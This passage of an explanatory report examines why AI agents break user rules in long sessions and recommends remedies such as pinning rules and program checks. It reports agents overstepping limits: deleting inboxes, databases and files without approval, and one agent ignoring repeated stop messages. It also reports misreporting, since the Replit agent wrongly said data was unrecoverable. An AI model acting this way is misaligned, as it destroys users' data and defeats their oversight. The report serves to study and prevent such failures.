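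Shen and colleagues also use a stricter measure, which counts a failure only if the agent acted safely in a matching run where the rule was restated. By this measure, GPT-5.5 failed 11.5% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 6.4% to 17.1%.

Surprisingly, 6,000 tokens were enough, even though frontier models can find a sentence in a prompt many times longer. GPT-5.5 could almost certainly have quoted the rule if asked. Restating the rule also made it more recent and confirmed that it still applied. After 84 messages about other subjects, an agent might take the shorter request as a complete statement of what the user now wants. The same wording caused almost no trouble in short sessions, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Shen and colleagues say that the comparison doesn't identify a mechanism of forgetting.

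#### What kind of reminder works

The researchers compared several remedies on Qwen3.5-4B, which broke the rule in 31.1% of the long sessions when the rule was not restated. A general instruction to recover and follow all earlier requirements lowered this only to 28.0%. Adding the three old messages that best matched the words of the new request lowered it to 16.5%.

Repeating the specific rule worked much better. A second model read each user message as it arrived, stored any lasting rule and added it to later requests it applied to, which reduced violations to 4.3%. Another version left the requests unchanged but had a program check each tool call against the stored rules before running it, which reduced violations to 2.1%. For the bank, a general line such as "remember all earlier instructions" would probably work much worse than repeating "send nothing to the applicant until a loan officer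 confirms" with each application.

### How a small risk accumulates

An agent that handles many tasks has many chances to break the same rule. If the risk is at least ε at each chance, the probability of at least one violation in n chances is at least

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If each opportunity to break a rule carries an independent 1% risk, the risk of at least one violation is 9.6% over 10 opportunities and 63% over 100. The bank's agent would have one opportunity per applicant. To keep the risk of sending any unapproved letter below 5% over 100 applicants, the risk for each applicant would have to be below about 1 in 2,000.

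The chances need not be independent, but the risk at each one must be at least ε, given that the agent has not yet broken the rule. Shen and colleagues give a counterexample in which the risk is 50% at the first chance and halves at each later one, so the agent has about a 29% probability of never breaking the rule. Restating the rule or starting a new session can also lower the risk and interrupt its accumulation.

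The 12.4% figure for GPT-5.5 therefore can't simply go into the formula. It is an average over 103 scenarios, and the agent may fail nearly every time in some and never in others. Repeating a scenario in which it never fails would add no risk.

Accumulation also affects how to read the records of real sessions. Even if a rule never loses influence, longer sessions will contain more violations because they contain more chances to break it. Gamage and Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by testing compliance at one fixed point.

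### Rules that models can repeat but still break

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested whether models that break a rule have lost track of it. They made two copies of each conversation at the point of the test. In one, the user asked the next question, and in the other, the user asked the model to state the rule. Because the copies were separate, asking about the rule couldn't remind the model to follow it.

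Most of the seven models were stable over 12 turns. Their average score was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Of the 79 failures, 47 came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models could state the rule correctly in 88.6% of the failures, or 84.4% excluding Gemini. Restating the rule led to a full repair in 53% to 100% of the failed cases, depending on the model.

A reply that follows the rule but answers the user's question badly also counts as a failure, so some of these failures may not be rule violations. The paper's tables are also inconsistent in places. For example, GPT-5.4-mini has an overall score of 98.4%, but its scores for the five types of rule average 89%.

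A longer test used 12 scenarios with rules about numbers, formats or logic. The six models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro complied 94.4% of the time at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50. For rules about numbers, they could always state the rule at turn 50 but followed it only 79.2% of the time. All five failures were miscounts within the reply, such as a wrong number of words. Models also miscount when prompts are short, so these failures are weak evidence that the rule had lost influence.

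*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) found a similar gap in conversations of only six turns. Seven models wrote research proposals from a brief with five to eight firm limits, while the user kept asking for more novelty or another component. The models could restate the brief almost perfectly at the end, but the share of final proposals that broke or stretched a correctly restated limit ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, according to one judge model.

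These rates depend heavily on the judge, and a second judge gave a range of 42.1% to 98.7%. The first judge classed about nine in ten of the cases as stretching a limit rather than breaking it. Human raters found an outright violation in 7.7% of the proposals written in one step and 36.6% of those written under pressure. When the user only said "Continue", the models kept to the brief better, so the number of turns alone doesn't explain the decline. A request for another component can conflict with a limit on cost or staff, and the models apparently followed the newer request.

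If a model can repeat a rule, compaction hasn't deleted it, but dilution could still be why the model broke it. Asking about the rule probably raises its attention scores, while asking the model to write a proposal or delete a file may not.

### Rules that compaction deletes

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a rule, a long series of ordinary tasks, and then a request that the rule forbade. In one test, the rule prohibited emailing anyone outside the company, and the user later asked the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer. The final request contains everything the agent needs to comply, so a refusal must come from the rule or from the model's own caution. The table shows how often seven models broke the rule.

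| What the agent had in its context | Violations |
|---|---|
| No rule at any point | 47% |
| The full history, with the rule | 0% |
| A summary of the history | 30% |
| A summary of the history, plus the exact rule | 0% |

Agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but broke it 38% of the time when the summary dropped it. These figures include sessions in which planted text interfered with the summary. In a separate check of 81 compacted sessions, a majority vote of three judge models gave similar rates of 0% and 40%.

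Chen then used GLM-5.1 to separate the effect of deleting the rule from the effect of context length. The model never broke the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and 0% of the time when the rule was restored to the same summary. This is convincing evidence that the missing rule caused the violations, but it doesn't show that the model would follow the rule in a much longer context.

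The violation rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. DeepSeek took the forbidden action more often after compaction than when it had never received a rule (59% against 37%). Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending task seem normal, but the difference is six runs out of 27 and could be due to chance.

#### Swapping the summarisers

The same model usually writes the summary and then continues the task. Chen separated the two jobs by giving each of three models summaries written by all three. The table shows the percentage of violations in 15 runs for each pairing.

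| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM had seemed to break the rule very rarely, but with DeepSeek's summary it did so in 53% of runs. Its earlier low rate came mostly from writing summaries that kept the rule. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent, which is slightly too strong. With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of runs and Claude in only 33%, so the acting model also matters.

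#### Which rules are most at risk

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for five company rules, such as a spending limit of $100 or a ban on emailing outsiders. For four widely accepted norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, the increase was only 6 points. Models learn such norms in training, so they can refuse to break them even when the context doesn't state them. Training doesn't cover rules specific to one company, such as which channel to send reports through or the bank's rule about loan officers.

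The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule appears. Many agent frameworks leave the system message out of compaction, so a rule there survives unchanged. Chen tested the same company rules in four places. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the user had stated the rule, by 45 when it was in the agent's stored memory, and by 33 when it came from a tool. Compaction made no difference when the rule was in the system message.

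As the word limit for the summary fell from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Violations also rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Chen deliberately used a tight limit in the main test, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for ordinary deployments.

#### How often summaries drop rules in realistic work

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports the link between deletion and violations with five other models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents never broke the operator's limits when the summaries kept them, but did so in 87% of runs when the researchers removed them, even though a permitted way to finish the task was always available. Because the researchers removed the limits deliberately, the result doesn't show how often summaries omit rules on their own.

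*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* provides some evidence on how often compaction drops rules. Agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as instructions about what to build. The paper also cites an earlier result by Wang and colleagues, who tested mostly open models with smaller context windows and found that only about 17% of user constraints survived compaction. All these figures measure how often rules went missing, not how often agents broke them.

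Developers could easily miss the problem because the agents' main work may not suffer. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on three demanding benchmarks whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens, probably because the agents could reread their own files.

#### Pinning the rule

In Chen's tests, a remedy called pinning reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. The software keeps an exact copy of each rule outside the summary and adds it back after every compaction. The copy took about 47 tokens.

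A pinned rule could make agents refuse too much, so Chen also tested similar actions that the rule allowed, such as an email to a colleague or a purchase below the limit. Agents completed 99% of these with the rule pinned and 90% with the rule in its original place in the full history, so pinning didn't appear to make agents refuse too much in these tests. Pinning requires software that can identify and quote the rule, so it can't be used for expectations that nobody has stated.

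### Telling dilution from deletion

The violations Chen found were clearly due to deletion, since restoring a short rule to the same summary stopped them. Dilution also poorly explains why summarisers leave rules out, because in the real programming sessions they dropped some kinds of instruction far more often than others. A summariser that keeps only what seems useful for the next step would do this even with perfect attention.

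Shen and colleagues' results are the closest match to dilution. The rule was present and nothing explicitly withdrew it, yet adding neutral text raised GPT-5.5's violation rate from 1.0% to 12.4%. But they tested only one chat length and didn't measure attention. The agent may instead have broken the rule because the new request didn't prompt it to look for an earlier one.

The declines measured by Gamage and by Canaverde and colleagues may also involve dilution, though a model that copies its own earlier violations would produce much the same curves. Kruthof's results look more like a conflict between instructions, and the counting errors in Zhu and Yuan's longer test look like a limit on ability, neither of which requires a long context.

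If the bank's agent sends an unapproved letter, the bank can check whether the rule was in the context at the time. If it was missing, pinning it or moving it to the system message should help. If it was present, the bank can rerun the step several times without the earlier applicants' files. If the agent then breaks the rule less often, those files probably contributed to the violation. If the rate doesn't change, the agent may be unable to follow the rule reliably, or another instruction may conflict with it.

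## Incidents with deployed agents

Deployed agents have broken explicit rules and destroyed data while doing ordinary work for well-meaning users. In one widely reported case, the user blames compaction. Reports of most other cases suggest that the cause was missing permission checks or the agent's false beliefs about the files, neither of which requires a long context.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her email. OpenClaw is an autonomous agent whose makers advertise that it can clear an inbox, send emails and manage a calendar (Fortune, 2026). Yue asked the agent in the chat to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (Yue's posts, reproduced in Willison, 2026).

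The agent began deleting mail in bulk. A screenshot of the chat shows a command to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what the agent was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times. It continued until she ran to the computer and ended the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports a loss of hundreds of emails.

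Yue had used the same workflow on a small "toy" inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox, she wrote, was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. This is roughly the comparison that defines an override, because the agent followed her instruction when there was less text. Her explanation also fits the simulations in which agents broke company rules that a summary had left out. In the screenshot, the agent had a cutoff date and a keep list but acted as if it needed no approval, as we would expect if the summary kept the details of the task and dropped the instruction about how to carry it out. But the agent may have drawn up the keep list after the compaction, in which case the list is not evidence of what the summary kept.

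No independent source has confirmed this account. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that no session log, full transcript or developer report is public. The summary alone would show whether the rule was missing.

Before the incident, Yue had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files, but she wrote that she might have missed one. Such an instruction would conflict with the rule to wait, and the agent might then have broken the rule even with both in its context. If the rule survived the summary, dilution is another possible explanation, since a huge inbox adds a lot of competing text.

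The agent later wrote that it had violated Yue's instruction. Her complaint presumably restated the instruction, so the agent's statement doesn't show that the instruction was still in its context during the deletions.

#### Why the stop messages failed

The agent also ignored Yue's stop messages, which is a separate failure. These messages were new and urgent, so the loss of an old instruction can't explain why they failed. A simpler explanation is that the software probably treated them as ordinary text for the model. It recognises a stop phrase only when the phrase makes up the whole message, and it checks against a fixed list. Within days, a release added "stop openclaw" and the exact message "do not do that" to that list, both of which Yue had sent (OpenClaw, 2026). Her other message, "Stop don't do anything", does not appear in the release notes and may still not work.

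#### Keeping the rule after compaction

The agent also wrote that it had saved the approval requirement to its memory as a hard rule. VelvetShark, a guide for OpenClaw users, similarly recommends putting lasting rules in MEMORY.md and AGENTS.md, because these files survive compaction and instructions typed in the chat do not.

A file on disk helps only if the software puts its text back in the context. In Chen's simulations, rules in stored memory fared little better than typed ones. A later change to OpenClaw's code, *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable* by efe-arv and jalehman, lets users choose which sections of AGENTS.md the software restores after each compaction. By default it restores "Session Startup" and "Red Lines", and it cuts the restored text off at 3,000 characters. This is a form of pinning, but it would not restore a rule that exists only in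 the chat, as Yue's did, or one past the cutoff.

Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success had made her overconfident. If the toy inbox never triggered compaction, she had not tested whether the rule would survive it. The bank would make the same mistake if it tested its loan agent on only two applicants when compaction starts with the sixth.

### The code freeze at Replit

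Replit is a platform where users build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, used it to build a web application around a database of business contacts. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he told the agent to freeze the code after nine days of work and later found that it had erased the database. Fortune (2025) reports that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

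The agent broke at least two rules. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent also wrote that it had ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. The freeze was evidently an instruction rather than a technical lock, since the agent could still run commands on the live database.

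The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but this explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible confession without any record of what led to its earlier output. It also wrote that Lemkin could not recover the data. Vanlightly reports that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got the data back, and The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that covers database changes.

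Dilution or compaction is only a supposition here, though it sounds likely after nine days of work. The number of days is weak evidence of how much text the agent had in its context when it deleted the database, or of whether that text included the freeze.

Some evidence also points against length as the main cause. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* quotes a post in which Lemkin complains that Replit was "constantly ignoring code freezes" even before the deletion. Tom's Hardware lists "rogue changes" and overwritten code among his earlier complaints. If the agent also broke freezes in short sessions, the deletion was not an override.

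Another possible explanation is that the agent lost track of whether a freeze was in force. In the same post, Lemkin wrote that he and the agent had rewritten core pages of the application that day, before the deletion, so he must have either lifted the freeze or imposed it after that work. A request to improve the application conflicts with an instruction to leave it alone unless the agent knows which came later.

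Geeks Around Globe reports that Replit's chief executive apologised and that the company introduced separate databases and safer rollbacks. Separating databases lets an agent work on a development copy without access to live data. These measures limit the damage an agent can do but don't make it more likely to obey a freeze. They are suited to an incident caused by a missing permission check, though they would be sensible precautions whatever the cause.

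### Only the test copy

In September 2026, a user told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to change only a test copy of a project. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the agent deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports only that it "allegedly" did so.

Cross and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* both attribute the deletion to a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes the contents of one folder appear inside another. If the test copy contained a junction to the original project, a command that seemed to delete only files in the copy would also delete the originals.

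The agent's actions broke the rule, but it may have been following the rule as well as it could, given its mistaken understanding of the folders. None of the three routes to override describes this well. The rule need not have lost influence, dropped out of the context or conflicted with anything else. Pinning or repeating the rule would not have helped, because the agent did not know which files belonged to the copy. Checking each file's true location before deletion would have been more useful.

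### Damage without a known broken rule

Several other incidents often appear alongside these. The reported failures don't involve an earlier rule, but they show other ways an agent can destroy data.

In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs terminal commands, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating the new folder first. The command to create it failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. When a destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can treat its name as a new name for the file, so each file moved there replaces the one before. The database's *Incident 1178* states that the moves overwrote all but one file. Gupta was only trying out the tool, according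 to Vanlightly, and a single misread result is enough to explain the loss.

More recent incidents also involve false beliefs. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database in July 2026 after mistaking it for a test one. The model had unrestricted rights to both, and the developer's backups saved only part of the data. In August, a Claude agent erased a developer's 700-gigabyte home directory during a test of safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the error to a variable collision, in which two parts of a program use the same name for different things, and says an automatic switch to an older model, Opus 4.8, may have contributed. Such switches make errors harder to diagnose because the model that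 made the error may not be the one the user chose.

An April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a startup, most clearly shows missing permission checks. Smith (2026) reports in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that an agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the code. It used the key to reach the live database, then deleted it and the backups. Whatever led the agent to do this, it could do so only because the key gave it far more access than the task required.

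These cases make it harder to blame a long context for any particular deletion, because agents also destroy data through failed commands, mistakes about file locations and excessive access, all of which can occur in long sessions too. Knowing that a session was long therefore doesn't establish that its length caused the damage.

### What incident reports can establish

A user may have little time to intervene. Claude Code deleted roughly 470 files a second, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. Yue had several minutes and noticed the problem, but she couldn't stop the agent from her phone.

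The damage depended heavily on whether a copy existed that the agent could not delete. In November 2026, Claude deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, while renumbering pages for him. Cross reports that Baude recovered the files because Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude could not delete. PocketOS lost its backups along with its data. The size of the loss is therefore a poor measure of how badly the model failed, since the same error can take an afternoon to fix or destroy a company's records.

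Published reports can't show how often agents break rules. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but the rate depends on the total number of sessions. It would be about 1 in 10,000 if there were two million sessions and about 1 in 10 million if there were two billion. The count also omits incidents nobody reported, and it covers all kinds of damage, not only damage from broken rules. Cyera sells security software for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to such cases.

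Public reports probably overrepresent sudden, visible losses and miss violations that leave no obvious trace. People are more likely to hear about an alignment director who loses her email, or a founder who posts daily about his project, than about an agent that sends one unapproved letter.

Accounts of these incidents differ on basic facts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that Yue's agent "tried to delete" her emails, while Windows Central reports that it deleted hundreds. Mallett describes Cursor as a product operated by Anthropic, but Anthropic made only the model the agent used. Such errors can make it harder to tell whether the model, the surrounding software or the user's settings failed.

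The causes are even harder to establish. Shen and colleagues cite Yue's case and others as motivation for their experiments, and they illustrate the problem with a story that looks almost the same as hers, in which an agent deletes email without the required approval. But they kept the rule in the context throughout, whereas Yue believes that compaction removed hers. Their violation rates therefore can't be used to estimate how likely her incident was.

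A developer with access to session logs could do much better. It could take all sessions in which a user set a rule that the agent later had a chance to break, and compare violations before compaction with violations after it, both when the summary kept the rule and when it didn't. The comparison would have to adjust for the number of chances in each session. For individual failures, the developer could restore the rule to the saved context and rerun the step on a copy of the user's files.

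## Comparisons of one model call with divided pipelines

Dividing a task among several model calls helps when a single call would make many more errors as its context fills up, and when each call's output can include everything the later calls need. If either condition fails, a single call usually does at least as well for the same amount of computation. When the problem is that the model breaks rules, there is better evidence for remedies that take less computation than division.

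### The arithmetic of a handoff

Suppose a single model call reads a whole loan file and makes the right decision 80% of the time. The bank could instead have three calls read one document each and a fourth decide from their reports. This design has four calls and three handoffs. If each of these seven parts works 97% of the time, failures are independent, and any failure makes the decision wrong, the divided design is right about 81% of the time (0.97⁷).

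The divided pipeline comes out one point ahead of the single call, but small changes in the numbers can reverse the choice. Each row of the table changes one number and keeps the rest the same.

| What changes | One call | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 81% |
| Each handoff works 95% of the time | 80% | 76% |
| The design needs a fifth call and a fourth handoff | 80% | 76% |
| The single call is right 85% of the time | 85% | 81% |
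| Each of the four calls works 99% of the time | 80% | 88% |

With the other numbers fixed, dividing the task improves results only if each handoff works at least 96.7% of the time. Few developers know the reliability of their handoffs that precisely. Real failures tend to cluster in difficult files, which would make the divided design somewhat better than this calculation suggests.

### A model with two costs

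Anchan and Sen extend this arithmetic to tasks of any length. They give each step a penalty of −ln(probability of success), so they can add penalties instead of multiplying probabilities. A step that works 97% of the time has a penalty of 0.030, and one that works 80% of the time has a penalty of 0.223.

In a single session, every step adds text to the context, which may make later steps fail more often. The attention tax is the increase in errors on a step compared with the same step in a fresh session. The name is slightly misleading, because the tax includes any increase in errors as the context grows, whatever the cause, and Anchan and Sen did not measure attention weights. The handoff tax is the increase in errors from starting with a short note instead of the full history, after adjusting for the difference in length.

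Suppose each step adds k tokens, each extra token raises the cost of a step by λ, each note has s tokens, and each handoff costs h. At step t, a single agent carries k(t − 1) − s more tokens than a fresh agent would, so its attention tax is λ times that number. Averaged over steps 2 to L, the tax is λ(kL/2 − s). Handing off after every step pays off once this average exceeds h, which happens when

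L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

In Anchan and Sen's example, an agent works through a ledger in which each transaction adds 400 tokens. With λ at 0.000005, notes of 300 tokens and a handoff penalty of 0.02, the formula gives a break-even point of 21.5 transactions, so the divided pipeline does better from 22 onwards. If the handoff penalty is 0.05, the divided pipeline does better only from 52. If λ is zero, it never does better, because the handoffs add a penalty and save nothing.

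Using a new agent for every transaction is also wasteful. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), which is between four and five in this example.

### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then tested the model on computer-generated ledgers, using gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The agent started with a balance of 50,000 and updated it after each transaction. Some transactions referred to an earlier one only by its ID, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a note. The single agent kept the whole session in its context. In the divided system, a fresh agent took over after every five transactions.

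The researchers measured the effects of context length and handoffs separately. The single agent got 2.7% of transactions wrong when its context was below 2,000 tokens and 71% wrong when it was above 36,000. To test handoffs, they let an agent process 12 transactions and then ran the next five twice, once in the same session and once in a fresh session that started from a note of about 183 tokens. The agent completed all five correctly in 81% of the continued sessions and 90% of the fresh ones, so a note can help even if it loses some information.

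After adjusting for context length, the estimated handoff tax was 0.036, which corresponds to a handoff that works about 96.5% of the time. This estimate is very uncertain, since the data are also compatible with handoffs that work only 84% of the time and with handoffs that lose nothing.

Based on these measurements, the model predicted a crossover at 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. The table shows the predicted and measured percentages of error-free ledgers. It excludes percentage fees because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong.

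| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, measured | Divided, predicted | Divided, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46 | 50 | 61 | 69 |
| 50 | 1 | 6 | 27 | 24 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |

Division won at all three lengths, and every prediction was within 9 points of the result. But the experiment did not test the crossover, because even the shortest ledgers had 20 transactions. A theory that division always wins would have predicted the same winners. Anchan and Sen also settled some details of the analysis after all the runs, so theirs were not predictions in the strictest sense.

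The two systems' computation was only partly equal. Both had a limit of 512 tokens per step, but tokens spent on notes did not count toward it. At 20 transactions, the divided system generated twice as many tokens as the single agent. At 100 transactions, the two generated about the same number and the divided system still did better, so generating more tokens can't explain the whole result. The single agent also read about ten times as much input, because it reread its history at every step.

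The task suited division unusually well because each note had to list the balance, all open holds and the last 12 transactions, which covers everything a later transaction could refer to. The bank can't write such a complete template for a surveyor's report, because it doesn't know in advance which remark will matter.

Anchan and Sen cite an extreme case in which Meyerson and colleagues divided a Towers of Hanoi puzzle into a million single steps and finished without an error. Several calls voted on each move, and each call received the exact position of every disk, so the handoffs lost almost no information. If each handoff worked 97% of the time, the chance of completing 200 without a failure would be about 0.2%.

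#### Right answers in the wrong format

The same model performed far better with neutral text. In a separate test, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated prose before short arithmetic problems. The model got 5.5% of the answers wrong without the prose and 6.0% wrong with all 63,000 tokens.

An instruction at the top of the prompt also told the model to end with a line that began "ANSWER:". The model always did so with the shortest prompts but left the line out of 25.5% of its replies to the longest. Of those 51 replies, 47 still gave the right number. The instruction was still in the prompt and nothing contradicted it, so this result fits dilution better than most of the failures in simulated agent sessions do. However, the added prose also moved the instruction further from the question.

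Splitting this task across several model calls would gain nothing if only the arithmetic matters. If the format matters too, splitting might help, but repeating one line next to the question might work just as well. Anchan and Sen expect that it would, but they did not test this.

### Equal thinking budgets

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, by Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela, reports the opposite result for questions that require chaining several facts. Tran and Kiela gave one call and five divided designs the same cap on reasoning tokens. In the design closest to a single call, a planner splits the question into steps, a separate call handles each step and passes on its result, and a final call assembles the answer. In another design, two calls answer independently and criticise each other, and a third chooses between their answers. The table gives the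 average percentage accuracy of four models on two sets of questions.

| Cap on reasoning tokens | One call | Step by step | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The divided designs clearly outperformed the single call only at the lowest token cap, and most of that advantage came from Google's Gemini models, which exceeded the cap. With a cap of 100 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported usage was about 300 reasoning tokens for the step-by-step design and 84 for the single call.

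At higher caps, the systems used different numbers of tokens despite having the same limit. With a cap of 10,000, Qwen3-30B used about 1,300 tokens alone and 4,100 in a debate on one set of questions, yet it was slightly more accurate alone. The single call's good results therefore don't come from extra computation. Debate was more accurate than the single call in some conditions, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions with a cap of 5,000, but its reported token count there was three times as high.

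Some of the divided systems' errors seem to come from information lost between steps. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cap of 1,000, there were 124 questions that only the single call got right and 72 that only the step-by-step design got right. For 23 of those 124 questions, the right answer appeared in the divided system's reasoning but not in its final answer.

These results are compatible with the ledger experiment. The prompts that Tran and Kiela publish contain a question but no documents, and the reasoning seldom exceeded a few thousand tokens, whereas the longest ledgers reached about 40,000. A single call therefore suffered little attention dilution that dividing the work could have reduced. Anchan and Sen explain the disagreement in the same way.

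#### Damaged reasoning

Tran and Kiela also predicted that divided pipelines would catch up with a single call if the single call could no longer use its context well. They tested this with Qwen3-30B by damaging the model's reasoning before it wrote its answer. The table shows accuracy on the harder questions.

| Damage to the reasoning | One call | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
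| 30 distractor sentences added | 25.6 | 23.3 |
| 70% of words deleted | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 70% of words masked | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 70% of tokens replaced at random | 20.0 | 22.5 |

Divided pipelines outperformed the single call only when masking or random replacement had corrupted most of the reasoning. The single call still did better when the added text was on a similar subject. This fits the broader evidence that the content of added text matters more than its amount, but it is weak evidence about long prompts, since 30 sentences are only a few hundred tokens.

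The step-by-step design lost almost nothing even in the worst case. One likely reason is that the damage affected the reasoning inside each call but not the results passed between calls. If so, the handoffs protected the divided system for a reason unrelated to attention.

### Planning a trip under a budget

In *HiMAP-Travel*, Bui, Li and Liu (2026) argue that a model planning a trip day by day breaks limits on the whole trip more often as search results pile up in its context. They call this constraint drift and attribute it to diluted attention. In their system, a coordinator gives each day a city and a suggested budget, and separate planners work on the days in parallel. A program outside the model adds up the spending and rejects any booking that would exceed the total budget or repeat a venue.

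On 1,000 test trips, 52.65% of the divided system's plans met every requirement, compared with 43.98% of a single planner's. Both used the same 8-billion-parameter model, training method and tools, and could make the same number of tool calls. The divided system used about 15% more tokens on a seven-day trip, so computation was close to equal.

It is much less clear that division produced the gain. On a smaller set of 180 trips, the full system scored 52.8% and the single planner 45.6%, but the divided system scored 43.2% without the checking program. Planners that work in parallel have no access to each other's bookings, so the program partly repairs a problem that division creates. A fair test would give the single planner the same program.

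The evidence for constraint drift is also weak. Bui and colleagues report that the single planner's budget satisfaction fell from 98% on the first day of a five-day trip to 42% on the last, while the divided system's fell only from 99% to 91%. But spending accumulates, so the share of trips within budget would probably fall from day to day even if the planner never lost track of the budget. The figures are also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper, a budget violation rate of 3–7% for the single planner.

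Division helped least on the hardest trips, which combine more days, cities and requirements. The gain there was 3.4 points, compared with about 11 on easier trips. If long records diluted attention to the budget, the hardest trips should have gained the most. Deleted text could also explain some of the single planner's failures. The researchers trained the models with a context window of 8,192 tokens, but the single planner used about 12,300 on a seven-day trip. If those tokens all belonged to one session, some of the early text may have been missing.

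### Dividing the reading

In *E-mem*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) split long conversations into segments of about 8,000 tokens, keeping the original text. When a question arrives, a program selects the relevant segments, a small model reads each one separately, and a larger model answers from the small model's reports.

Wang and colleagues tested E-mem on LoCoMo, a set of questions about conversations that span many sessions. E-mem reached an F1 score of 54.2 with GPT-4o mini as the larger model. When GPT-4o mini read the selected segments itself, the score fell to 38.3. They attribute the drop to attention dilution and the "lost in the middle" effect.

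This comparison did not equalise computation, because the divided version also ran Qwen3-4B on every selected segment. The paper reports 2,271 small-model tokens per question, which is less than one segment, so the count presumably leaves out most of the text the model read. The ablation also removes Qwen3-4B, which is newer than GPT-4o mini and may be better at finding evidence.

GPT-5.1, a stronger model, nearly closed the gap without any assistants, scoring 52.3. On questions that combine facts from several places, it beat E-mem by 44.5 to 42.6. Division may therefore help weak models but lose its advantage as models improve.

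A test of segment size gives better evidence of a trade-off. With the total text fixed at about 32,000 tokens, E-mem scored 45.9 with 4,000-token segments, 50.7 with 8,000-token segments and 43.0 with a single 32,000-token segment. This matches Anchan and Sen's idea that tasks have a best chunk size. But the test used only one conversation, and smaller segments also let the program choose text from more parts of it.

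### Matching remedies to causes

Dividing the task won't restore a rule that the summary left out, and repeating a rule won't help a model combine 40 fields. The table lists the most direct remedy for each cause.

| Cause | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Other text resembles or contradicts the needed text | Remove the other text | Tested, with mixed results |
| A rule in the context has too little influence | Repeat the exact rule next to the request | Tested |
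| Compaction drops a rule | Keep an exact copy outside the summary | Tested |
| Compaction drops a fact | Keep searchable notes | Plausible |
| The answer depends on many features | Combine them with code | Plausible |
| An agent knows a rule but acts against it | Check each action by program | Tested |
| Errors build up over many dependent steps | Divide the task | Tested on ledgers |
| Two instructions conflict | Delete one or say which takes priority | Plausible |

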